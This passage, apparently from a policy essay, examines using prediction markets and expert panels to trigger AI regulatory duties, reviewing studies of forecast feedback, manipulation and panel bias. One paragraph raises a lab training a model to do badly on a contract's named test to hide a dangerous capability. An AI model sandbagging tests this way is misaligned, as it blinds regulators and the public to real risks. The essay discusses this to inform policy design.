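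Real prices sometimes move as the model predicts. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, who found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination results. Investors presumably expected supervisors to step in.

In the AI example, a price of 4 cents could mean a 4% risk with no duty expected, or a 20% risk with the duty expected to take effect. To use the price, a regulator would need inspectors who can tell a 4% risk from a 20% risk. Those differ by a factor of five, and forecasters usually disagree by far more than that about extreme AI risks. Inspectors who can read a lab's records might do better than the forecasters.

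### Committing to a rule, or adding a second market

A forecast trigger in a statute leaves no room for the inspectors' judgment, because the duty starts automatically at a set price. Bond and colleagues show in their Proposition 6 that a regulator who commits in advance to a rule based on one security's price can't achieve its preferred policy. Such a rule has an equilibrium only if every level of danger produces a different price. If two levels shared a price, the rule would treat them alike, and their prices would then differ. But the preferred policy gives some different levels the same price, as with the two meanings of 4 cents, so the rule must depart from that policy somewhere. In the model, the departures cover a range at least as wide as the improvement from intervention at the cutoff.

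Suppose, for example, that a duty strengthens steadily as the market price rises, from nothing at 5 cents to full strength at 15 cents, where it removes 80% of the risk. Suppose also that a fully informed regulator would want the full duty when the risk is 10% or higher and no duty when it is lower.

| Risk without the duty | Consistent price | Strength of the duty | Preferred strength |
|---|---|---|---|
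| 8% | 6.8 cents | 18% | None |
| 20% | 10.8 cents | 58% | Full |
| 40% | 13.3 cents | 83% | Full |

Each level of risk now has its own market price, so the regulator can infer the risk from the price. The drawback is too much regulation at 8% and too little at 20%. This approach still seems better than an on-off trigger with no consistent price, and it resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap on scaling.

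Proposition 5 offers a more complete fix by adding a second market on whether the intervention will happen. A harm price of 4 cents then implies an underlying risk of 20% if the duty price is near $1, or 4% if the duty price is near zero. With both markets, the preferred policy is the only equilibrium, however poor the regulator's own information. The intervention must be public and verifiable, which is easy to arrange for a duty written into law.

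However, the regulator also has to know how well the duty works. If the duty is certain to be imposed and removes 80% of the risk, a harm price of 4 cents implies a risk of 4/(1 − 0.8), or 20%, without the duty. A regulator who thinks the duty removes only 50% would calculate 8% and decide not to impose it. In the model, this effect is known, but for AI it is one of the guesses in the cost-loss rule. The second market would also let people bet on whether the duty is imposed, giving them another motive for manipulation.

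### Weaker reasons to trade

Bond and colleagues assume that the price already reflects everything traders know. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) models how that information gets into the price. Each trader dislikes risk and has a partial signal about a firm. If the government helps weak firms based partly on its own information, it reduces the risk traders face from what they don't know, so they bet more on their own signals. If the government relies more on the price, it reduces that risk less, so traders bet less and the price becomes less informative.

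The same logic would apply to a contract on AI harm, where someone betting against the harm is safer if inspectors might catch a danger that the market missed. In Bond and Goldstein's model, a government considering moderate corrective action does best if it commits in advance to rely on prices somewhat less than will seem right once it sees them. They suggest that an official who is overconfident in their own information could achieve this.

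The two models differ on the effects of publishing the regulator's estimate. In Bond and colleagues' model, publishing it removes the equilibria with too much or too little intervention, although it can't make up for a poor estimate. They also warn that banks might give examiners less access if the findings became public. Bond and Goldstein find that publishing the estimate weakens traders' incentives by removing some of their advantage, while publishing the government's policy goals strengthens those incentives. The concerns about access and incentives both favour publishing the rule but keeping the inspectors' findings sealed, as Abaluck proposes for his evaluators' explanations.

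Bond and Goldstein find that relying on prices makes traders bet more when the resulting action amplifies a firm's condition, as closing a weak bank does, and less when the action is corrective. A duty meant to bring down a high risk is corrective, so the finding that traders bet less is the relevant one.

### Bonds that convert at a market price

Banking has a close parallel to an automatic forecast trigger. After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists proposed that banks issue bonds that turn into shares when the bank's share price falls to a set level. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) showed that such bonds can have two consistent prices or none.

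Suppose a bank has ten shares and owes $80 to ordinary bondholders and $10 to holders of these convertible bonds. The bonds convert when the share price falls to $1. The outcome depends on how many new shares the bondholders receive:

| New shares | Bank's assets | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $105 | $1.50 | $0.83 | Either |
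| 5 | $98 | $0.80 | $1.20 | Neither |
| 10 | $98 | $0.80 | $0.90 | Conversion |

With ten new shares, the bondholders exchange a $10 claim for shares worth $10 at the trigger price. Conversion then moves no value between bondholders and shareholders, so it can't push the share price back across the trigger. But it also can't penalize shareholders or managers for taking risks, and that penalty was part of the bonds' appeal.

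The published version, *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015), gave the absence of any expected transfer as a general condition for a single equilibrium. Pennacchi and Tchistyi later found an error that invalidates the paper's Theorem 1 (*On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, 2019), so the general condition is not reliable. The one-date arithmetic above does not depend on it. When Sundaresan and Wang revised their paper in late 2011, no bank had issued a bond with a market trigger. Lloyds and Rabobank had tied their bonds to accounting ratios, which are indicator triggers.

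For AI, the example suggests tying the duty to a forecast that the duty would barely change. Suppose the market forecasts whether any lab will have a model that passes a certain virology test by next June, and the duty is to secure such models and screen their users. The duty makes harm less likely but has little effect on when the capability arrives, so traders can price the contract without guessing whether the duty will start. This wouldn't work for a pause, which is meant to delay the capability. Even with a suitable forecast, legislators would still have to estimate how much harm would follow from the capability.

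### Forecasts that assume no new duty

A more direct remedy is to ask for forecasts that assume a particular decision. Abaluck's evaluators assume that a lab's research goes ahead, and Hanson's futarchy has a separate market for each decision. In the running example, a market that assumes no duty would stand at 20 cents whatever traders expected the regulator to do. The duty could then start without contradicting the forecast, and the exchange would cancel the trades. A second market, which assumes the duty applies, would stand at 4 cents, and the difference between the two prices would show how much the duty helps.

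A conditional forecast gives the risk in cases where the duty stays off. This may differ from a causal forecast, which gives the risk if the regulator were simply to leave the duty off. Suppose a lab's plans are equally likely to be dangerous, with a 36% risk, or fairly safe, with a 4% risk, so the average risk is 20%. The duty removes 80% of the risk in either case. Traders don't know which kind of plan the lab has, but they know that inspectors will investigate and that the regulator will impose the duty on any plan that looks dangerous.

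| How often inspectors are right | Forecast assuming no duty | Forecast assuming the duty | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| 75% | 12% | 5.6% | 6.4 points |
| 90% | 7.2% | 6.6% | 0.6 points |
| 95% | 5.6% | 6.9% | −1.3 points |

The duty's true average benefit is 16 points in every row. But when the inspectors are accurate, the duty looks useless or even harmful because the regulator applies it mostly to dangerous plans. At 90% accuracy, the forecast that assumes no duty is also below the 10% threshold, so a trigger based on that forecast would not fire.

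Good inspectors help a regulator interpret an ordinary market but distort a conditional one. The distortion disappears if the price determines the decision immediately, before anyone learns more, or if the regulator decides by lottery. It remains if an automatic trigger can impose the duty at any point in the year, because the duty is less likely to take effect in years with good news.

Conditional markets also give traders a reason to hide how large they think a risk is. Suppose the duty starts when the price reaches 10 cents, the price is now 8 cents, and a trader believes the risk without the duty is 20%. The trader can pay up to 9.9 cents for contracts they expect to be worth 20 cents on average. If their buying pushes the price to 10 cents, the duty starts and the exchange cancels every trade, so they make no profit. The trader therefore stops at 9.9 cents, and the duty stays off even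 though the trader's own estimate is twice the threshold.

### What honest forecasts require

Hanson's original 1999 design for decision markets, which cancels trades on options not chosen, has this flaw in general. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that it doesn't reward accuracy as an ordinary prediction market does. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's estimated chance of profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

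If the forecaster reported honestly, the company would choose wind. The forecaster would earn nothing, because the market was already right about wind and nobody would test the correction on solar. If the forecaster instead falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the forecaster earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

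Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the best strategy for each forecast only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. The organiser must also divide each score by the probability with which the chosen option was selected. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for proportionally more.

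The organiser can make the chance of the unwanted option as small as they like. When the forecast passes 10%, a law could start the duty in 99% of cases, and in the other 1% leave it off and multiply the forecasters' scores by 100. The law would then deliberately leave the public exposed to a 20% risk once in every hundred alarms. That might be acceptable for an audit requirement, but I can't imagine a legislature accepting it for a pause meant to prevent mass deaths. With one alarm a year, the first test would also take about a century to arrive on average.

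Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that an exchange could run such a market by trading contracts, with the same expected payoffs as the scoring version. Trading contracts makes the design easier to build but doesn't remove the lottery. Chen and colleagues describe how a decision-maker could avoid the lottery by asking a single expert to recommend an action and designing the payment so that the best action is also the most profitable one to recommend. This works for a broad class of goals, but the law would then depend on one person's advice instead of an aggregated forecast.

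The proof that the design rewards honest forecasts applies only to forecasters who care solely about the score for their current forecast. It doesn't cover someone who misleads other traders now to profit from correcting them later, or someone who cares which option wins.

### What carries over to panels

Some of these results don't apply to panel members, because they hold no contracts. They have no trading risk for the government to reduce, and no transfer like the one between shareholders and bondholders takes place among them. But the basic contradiction still applies if a panel estimates the chance that the harm will actually happen. Honest members must then allow for the effect of the duty, and they face the same choice between 4% and 20%. Bernanke and Woodford's result covers professional forecasters as well as asset prices.

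A panel has the clear advantage that it can answer a causal question. An organiser can ask members to estimate the risk if the regulator did not impose the duty, whatever its inspectors found. An exchange can't easily sell a contract on this, because a contract has to pay out on something that happens. But paying the panel for accuracy brings back the scoring problem, since nobody can score the answer if the regulator does impose the duty. Abaluck's evaluator models have the same problem. They may have no money at stake, but their record on these questions would come only from cases where the regulator let the research continue.

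Panel members may also care whether the duty applies, because they work for a lab or fear AI. Paying them for accuracy only weakly deters them from misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a panel pays each member $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score. A member who believes the risk is 20% but reports 9% loses, on average, 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.09)², or about $12, compared with reporting honestly. One member can rarely move a median across the threshold, but several with the same interest could.

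Chen and colleagues mention a 2012 proposal by Boutilier to remove experts' reason to mislead by compensating them for decisions they dislike. For a lab employee with valuable shares, the compensation could be enormous, and the organiser would have to know how much the employee stood to lose.

*Trading for Bailouts* (Ahnert, Machado and Pereira, 2020) models a similar conflict of interest in a market. A large trader knows whether a firm is in trouble and gains privately if the government rescues it. The trader sells on bad news, which reveals the trouble, but may avoid trading or even sell on good news to keep a rescue possible. This doesn't always work, because a government already reluctant to intervene may learn to ignore the market and rescue fewer firms. Similarly, a panel member who wants a pause could withhold reassuring evidence, and one who opposes it could withhold alarming evidence.

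Ahnert and colleagues find that a government can learn more from a market by promising a minimum level of support before looking at it, because informed traders then have less to gain from distorting the government's decision. A legislature could similarly require reporting and audits regardless of the forecast, and make only additional duties depend on it. Panel members would then have less at stake in each answer, though if those duties included a pause, they would still have plenty of reason to skew their answers.

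## Experiments and real cases of manipulated forecasts

The feedback problem arises even when traders are honest, but a forecast trigger also gives some people a reason to cheat. A developer facing a pause would gain from a lower forecast, and a rival or campaigner who wants the pause would gain from a higher one. They could trade to move the price, change the event or how it is measured, or influence the ruling on whether it happened.

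### What it costs to move a price

On an obscure question, buyers and sellers may rarely meet, so an organiser can have a program quote prices and trade with anyone who comes. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* mentions the best-known design, Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, it sets the price of a further "yes" contract and the cost of any purchase as follows:

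Price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))
Cost of a purchase = the resulting rise in b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter, b. With a larger b, a given purchase moves the price less, but the sponsor can lose more. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or about $69,000 when b is $100,000.

Suppose a pause starts when the price is above 10%. The price is 30%, and a developer buys "no" contracts until it falls to 10%. The number of "yes" contracts hasn't changed, so the sum in the formulas has to triple, which costs b ln 3, or about $110,000. The developer receives about 135,000 contracts that pay $1 each if the harm doesn't occur:

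No harm: a gain of $135,000 − $110,000 = $25,000
Harm: a loss of $110,000
Expected loss if 30% was right: 0.3 × $110,000 − 0.7 × $25,000 = about $15,000

If the price is already near the threshold, a push costs far less.

| Push | Outlay | Expected loss if the starting price was right |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% down to 10% | $110,000 | $15,400 |
| From 12% down to 10% | $18,200 | $210 |
| From 8% up to just over 10% | $2,200 | $240 |

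In the ladder of duties above, a pause cost $30 billion a year. A developer that bore a tenth of that cost would lose about $8 million a day, so it would recover the $15,400 if the pause were delayed by three minutes.

Opposing traders make this more expensive. A trader who knows that 30% is right can push the price back up for about $25,000 and expect to gain $15,400, which is what the developer expects to lose. If traders did this every hour for a month, the developer would have to push the price down 720 times, at a total expected loss of $11 million, but a month without the pause would be worth about $250 million to it. For the developer to expect to lose $250 million on a single push, b would have to be about $1.6 billion, and the sponsor would risk losing $1.1 billion.

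Real markets on such subjects are small. Asterisk (2026) found that the median market on risks such as military strikes and bank failures had a total trading volume of $82,000, less than the amount spent on the first push in the table.

Manipulators can make a market more accurate, because other traders can profit by doing research and betting against them. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants to move the price to a target that other traders don't know. The traders allow for the average target, so it doesn't affect the price, and greater uncertainty about the target can raise average accuracy by making research more profitable. This requires traders who can find out the truth and have enough money to bet on it.

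### Whether false prices last

Early field evidence suggested that attempts to manipulate betting markets had little lasting effect. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets on two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and also studied a century of attempts to move political markets. In almost every case, the price moved at first but soon returned close to its earlier level.

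Hanson, Oprea and Porter found similar resilience in a 2006 laboratory experiment. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. Students traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them could rule out one of the two wrong amounts and half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some students also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that these traders wanted to push the price up and allowed for it, so the bonus had no effect on the accuracy of prices.

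The largest field experiment had the opposite result. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency that they could then convert into donations to charity. Many of the questions were about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. They skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

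| Time since the push | Gap between prices pushed up and prices pushed down |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

They then repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, pushing each price by four points at an average cost of $15.72 per market. The gap seemed to close faster, but it was still there on every day they recorded, over about a week.

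Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders treating the price as evidence. In their computer simulations, a market of 11 traders who ignore the price reverses about 40% of a push to the price. If the traders adopt the price as their own belief, they reverse none of it. Racegoers have seen many races and broadly agree on what the odds should be, so a strange price looks wrong to them. Few people have firm views about the probability of an AI disaster, so false prices on that subject should last unusually long.

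The pushes in this experiment were tiny and the markets small, with an average of 27 traders each. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer in a market with millions of dollars in it, because correcting it would take more money and because other traders would assume that anyone spending so much knew something.

### When the manipulator cares only about the decision

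None of the people in these studies had much to gain from a false price. Rasooly and Rozzi had nothing to gain beyond their research, and the students in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment had to bear their own trading losses. Such losses would matter little to a developer trying to avoid a pause. A law also gives the developer a precise target, since a price just below the threshold is worth as much to it as a price of zero.

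Deck and colleagues designed their experiment around a manipulator of this kind. Eight students traded an asset that paid either 100 or 0, and each had a private hint that was right two times out of three. Observers watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the asset would pay. The manipulator knew the answer and began with a third of all the money in the market, but kept no trading profits and was paid only when observers invested in the wrong outcome.

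The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, and 0.02 in the session with them. The 30 observers in that last session did no better than guessing, and the inexperienced ones tended to choose the wrong answer. The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods they took part in, while ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their money. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism depends on the opposite result, in which informed traders profit at the manipulators' expense.

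This is the most worrying result for a forecast trigger, but it comes from a single session with eight ordinary traders, and a different group might have resisted the manipulation better. The unfilled offers to buy and sell stayed informative, because the manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but made only 22% of the offers. The most successful observers paid attention to those offers and ignored the prices. A trigger based only on the last price would miss the information in the offers.

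Suspicion of manipulation can also do damage, even when nobody attempts it. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021, *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*), suspicion alone led managers to underuse the information in prices and choose worse policies. An automatic trigger avoids this problem because officials can't ignore the price, but that also means they can't ignore a price that looks false.

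### A price trigger in the laboratory

No bank has issued bonds that convert when a market price hits a trigger, so the best evidence on automatic price triggers comes from experiments with students. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) reports 34 sessions with 424 students. In each trading period, ten students traded an asset worth between $2 and $8. Each saw either its true value or a figure 60 cents lower, without knowing which. With no trigger, prices were typically within 14 to 28 cents of the true value.

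The experimenters then added an intervention that changed the asset's value by $2, up in some sessions and down in others. It was meant to occur when the asset was worth less than $5. In some periods it happened automatically if the median price was below $5. In others, three students playing regulators saw the price and each decided whether to intervene, and the computer picked one of their decisions at random.

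When intervention added $2, it resembled a duty that lowers a high risk, because in both cases acting on the price pushes it back across the threshold. In this case, the automatic trigger wrongly failed to intervene in 58% of periods when the true value was between $4.40 and $4.99, because traders expected the intervention and bid the price above $5. The trigger made few mistakes when the value was further from $5.

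The regulators erred less often just below the threshold, 34% of the time, but they also intervened wrongly half the time when the value was between $5.00 and $5.59. Some sessions added a market on whether the regulator would intervene, which solves the problem in Bond and colleagues' theory. The added market made prices more informative and confined the errors to a narrower range of values, but did little to reduce their overall number.

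Davis and Prescott (2017), in *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion*, followed this up with experiments on 234 students. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), the automatic trigger did better than the regulators in every version in which intervention raised the asset's value, but the regulators did as well or better when intervention lowered it. In one version, each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the asset's true value. Traders behaved as if the regulators always knew it, and regulators who didn't know then made so many errors that the automatic trigger still did better.

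For a corrective AI duty, these results favour an automatic rule over an official who has little information besides the price. They are less relevant to an official who has inspectors in the labs. The experiments also did not measure manipulation, because they left out the bondholders, who in a real bank might try to force a conversion by driving the share price down.

### Large traders on real exchanges

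In the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign, one trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost about $4 million. Romney's price stayed several points higher there than on the rival exchange Betfair. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined two years of Intrade's transactions and warned that wealthy partisans might manipulate such markets. The trader may have wanted to make Romney's campaign look stronger, or may just have expected Romney to win. If it was manipulation, it was cheap compared with the roughly $1 billion each side spent on the campaign.

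Similar suspicions arose in October 2024, when a French trader moved the price on Polymarket by betting about $30 million on Donald Trump. The trader told The Wall Street Journal that the only aim was to make money and that private polls had informed the bets. The trader won about $85 million. If an exchange had cancelled those bets as manipulation, it might have removed good information from the price.

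Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, proposes trusting a price movement less if it reverses quickly or comes from a few large accounts. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Trump's price on Polymarket rose by 11 points, but four hours later it was only two points above its earlier level. A rule that waits before acting on a price change would ignore such a spike. Discounting large accounts is harder to justify, because it would have discounted the French trader too. Nechepurenko also reports that an order of a given size moved the price more than ten times as much early in 2024 as near the election. A market on an AI disaster would have no election day to attract traders, so its price might stay that easy to move for years.

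### Changing the event or its measurement

Making a bet come true is sometimes easier than moving its price. In October 2025, people had bet about $84,000 on which words Coinbase's managers would use in a call with investors. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive, ended the call by reading out the words that had not yet been said. The following month, a map published by the Institute for the Study of War briefly showed a Russian advance near the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket used the map to settle a bet on the town. The institute later said the edit was unauthorised.

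Forecasts about AI are especially easy to manipulate because the labs control many of the events being forecast. A lab can choose when to release a model and how hard to push it in a test. Asterisk found that Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model depend on Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Arena with a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one it released.

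A lab can change the outcome being forecast without cheating. If it delays building a dangerous capability to stay below a threshold, the trigger has reduced the danger without firing. It is cheating if the lab builds the capability and hides it, for example by training a model to do badly on the test named in the contract. Other people's trades can't correct for this if everyone outside the lab sees the same false result.

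### Who decides what happened

When traders dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA usually vote on it, in proportion to the tokens they have staked. These voters may also have bets on the outcome. In March 2025 they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although it had not. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its guidance but gave no refunds. A few months later, in a market with more than $200 million in trades, voters ruled that Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit, though several news outlets had described his outfit as one.

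Traders price a contract by predicting how it will be resolved, so the prospect of a bad ruling can distort a forecast trigger long before anyone makes the ruling. Suppose traders think there is a 15% chance of an AI-assisted attack next year, and a 50% chance that, if one happened, the people in charge of resolution would accept that the model contributed substantially. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 7.5 cents, and a trigger set at 10% would not fire, even though traders put the risk of an attack at 15%. A lab could bring this about without buying any contracts, by convincing traders that nobody would ever prove its model's role.

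If a legal duty depended on one of the lab-funded markets that Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose, the labs would be paying for the forecast that determines whether the duty applies to them. They could influence the forecast by choosing which questions to fund and how to word them.

### Insiders

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The same month, Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets that allegedly drew on classified military information. In January, an account opened days earlier won about $400,000 on bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, placed shortly before US forces captured him.

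A trigger's designers might welcome some of this trading. Suppose the price of a contract on AI harm is 10%, and an employee learns of a test result that implies the true risk is 60%. In Hanson's market with a b of $100,000, the employee can buy until the price reaches 60% and expect to make about $75,000. The regulator then learns from the price something that the lab may have wanted to keep quiet. Forbidding employees to trade excludes from the market the people most likely to notice a danger early.

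Insider trading raises practical objections as well as moral ones. Other traders lose to insiders and may stop trading, which makes the price easier to manipulate. An employee who plans to profit from a discovery has a reason to hide it from colleagues and inspectors until the trade is complete. Some insiders can also bring about the event they bet on. The incentive to reveal a serious danger by trading is weak, because the employee risks a career for $75,000, while shares in the lab might be worth far more if the danger stays secret.

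A regulator can get the same information without the bets. Abaluck's evaluator models would read the labs' records directly, and a law could protect and reward employees who report dangerous results. Either is probably better than trading when the regulator knows in advance what information to ask for, but trading has the advantage when nobody thought to ask.

### How panels can go wrong

An official can get a particular answer from an expert panel without asking anyone to lie. AI specialists have often published their views, so the official can appoint people who honestly hold the right ones. The gap between the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% shows how much the choice of panelists can matter. A law can reduce the official's freedom by defining a large pool of eligible forecasters and requiring that members be drawn from it at random. Legislators would then fight over the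 definition of the pool, but they would do so before anyone knew which answer would suit them.

Members may also shade their answers. Suppose 11 of them honestly estimate a risk, in percent, as:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, 22

The mean is 8% and the median is 7%. Suppose a pause starts at 10%. If the rule uses the mean, the member who thinks 8% could start the pause alone by answering 30%. If it uses the median, three of the members below 10% would have to raise their answers past 10%. Trimming gives somewhat weaker protection than the median here. The mean is 6.9% after dropping the two highest and two lowest answers. One member can't push it past 10%, but two can, for example if those who think 5% and 7% both answer 100%.

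The median also gives members no reason to exaggerate if they want the panel's number to be as close as possible to their own estimate, because exaggerating either changes nothing or moves the median further from that estimate. But this doesn't protect against someone who wants a pause, because that person cares only about which side of 10% the number falls on.

Bank staff manipulated the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR, which was a trimmed average of a panel's estimates. Each day a group of large banks stated the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The compilers dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result. In 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million in penalties after regulators found that its traders had asked the colleagues who submitted its estimates to skew them. Staff at other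 banks had done the same, sometimes working together.

Trimming limited how much each bank could move the average, but the traders' positions were so large that even a shift of a hundredth of a percentage point was valuable. An answer that the compilers discarded could still help the traders, because it kept in the average another answer that would otherwise have been dropped. In the 11-member panel, if the member who thinks 8% answers 100%, the rule drops that answer, but the trimmed mean still rises from 6.9% to 7.9%.

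Credit ratings show what can happen when the subject of a forecast pays for it. Before 2008, banking rules in many countries let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and the issuers of those securities chose and paid the rating agencies. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Honest mistakes about house prices explain part of this, but an agency that gave lower ratings also risked losing business to a competitor. Forecasters would face the same pressure if AI labs could choose who forecasts for them.

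Excluding everyone with a financial interest in AI would deprive a panel of much of its knowledge of what the labs are doing. One compromise is to have lab employees give evidence and answer questions while only members without such interests submit estimates. This doesn't address members who have strong opinions about AI but no financial interest in it. They may be as keen to influence the result as any investor, and a financial disclosure form won't identify them.

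### Defences with evidence behind them

The best-supported defence for a market is to have many active traders. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, markets with more traders than the median reversed 33% of a push within a week, compared with 17% for the others. A second public forecast may also help. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, traders reversed 47% of the push, against 23% elsewhere, but the difference was only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so something else about the markets may explain the results. Even in the most resistant group, markets where somebody had traded in the previous day, about half of the push remained after a week.

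Averaging a price over time protects against manipulation that fades within hours, like the changes in racetrack odds. It works much less well when the effect mostly lasts, as it did in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold. A single five-point push there would have moved a 30-day average by more than three points.

Deck and colleagues suggest looking for unusually heavy trading and relying on unfilled offers when it occurs. Their manipulators did raise the number of trades per period, from about 16 to 26. A manipulator who knew the regulator was watching the offers could fake those too, and Deck and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

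A large official statistic of the kind that Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh recommend seems to be the safest source for resolving contracts. The disputes described above concerned a map, an outfit and an unsigned deal, none of which official statistics cover. Official statistics don't cover AI-assisted attacks either, so this defence works much better for contracts on employment than for contracts on catastrophe.

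A panel's median resists a few extreme answers as a matter of arithmetic, so this doesn't need an experiment. It is much less certain how well random selection and conflict-of-interest rules would protect a panel whose answer could stop an industry, since the banks that set LIBOR cheated for far smaller gains.

A legislature can also reduce the incentive to manipulate a forecast by tying lighter duties to it. A developer that bore a tenth of the cost of the ladder's reporting duty would save $2 million a year by preventing that duty from taking effect, compared with $3 billion for the pause. If a forecast can start a pause, the law needs a check besides the market price, such as a panel that must agree or inspectors who can examine the lab, so that the developer would have to mislead them as well as the market.

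## Central banks that tied policy to forecasts

Between 2012 and 2021, three large central banks published conditions for changing interest rates that included a forecast. The banks mostly made these forecasts themselves, so nobody could manipulate them by trading. The conditions were a form of forward guidance, in which a bank tells the public how it will set future rates. All three banks had already cut short-term rates about as far as they thought they could. By promising to keep those rates low for longer, they hoped to reduce the cost of long-term loans, which depends on the short-term rates that lenders expect.

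The banks used forecasts for much the same reason as Abaluck. A change in interest rates takes a year or two to have its full effect on prices, so a bank that waits for inflation to appear in the statistics acts late.

### The Federal Reserve in 2012

The Federal Reserve (2012) announced in December that it expected to keep its main interest rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as:

- unemployment was above 6.5%;
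- projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, half a point above the Fed's goal;
- people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained "well anchored", meaning close to that goal.

The Fed called these conditions thresholds and said it would consider other information too. It did not specify in the announcement whose inflation projection counted, but Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, told reporters that the rate-setting committee would form a collective judgment, using outside forecasts and statistical models among other evidence.

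Unemployment fell faster than the Fed expected. In 2012 it had projected that the thresholds would not be met until 2015 (The MReport, 2012), but unemployment was down to 6.3% by April 2014. The committee had already dropped the unemployment threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7%, and replaced it with a general promise to assess progress on jobs and inflation. Projected inflation never came near 2.5%, so the forecast condition was never tested.

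The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, with unemployment at 5%. In the Fed's December 2012 projections, 13 of 19 policymakers had expected the first rise in 2015. They correctly predicted the year but misjudged unemployment. An automatic trigger at 6.5% unemployment would have raised rates about a year and a half before the committee chose to.

### The Bank of England in 2013

In August 2013, the Bank of England said it did not intend to raise its main rate from 0.5% until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) lists three "knockouts", any one of which would cancel the promise:

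- the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee thought it more likely than not that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead would be 2.5% or higher, against a target of 2%;
- medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored;
- a separate committee, responsible for financial stability, judged that low rates posed a significant threat that regulators couldn't contain by other means.

The first knockout is the closest any of these banks came to a forecast trigger, because it set a threshold for a probability. Committee members were to average the probabilities for the two quarters. If they saw a 46% chance of inflation at or above 2.5% in the first quarter and a 52% chance in the second, the average would be 49% and the promise would stand. Even then, each member could judge that inflation had breached the limit and vote accordingly.

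The Bank saw that its inflation projection depended on its estimate of how many workers and machines were idle, so overestimating that number would also make the projection too low. The second knockout was an outside check based on surveys and financial prices, but some of these measures referred to a different price index and others looked only a year ahead.

The Bank chose unemployment as its main indicator partly because the figure comes out monthly, is rarely revised by much and moves slowly, so it was unlikely to cross 7% and then cross back. Carney, the Bank's governor, also argued that unemployment would work as an indicator whatever happened to productivity, which had been unusually weak. If productivity recovered, firms could grow without hiring many people, so unemployment would fall slowly and rates would stay low for longer. If it didn't, unemployment would fall quickly and the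 Bank would reconsider rates sooner.

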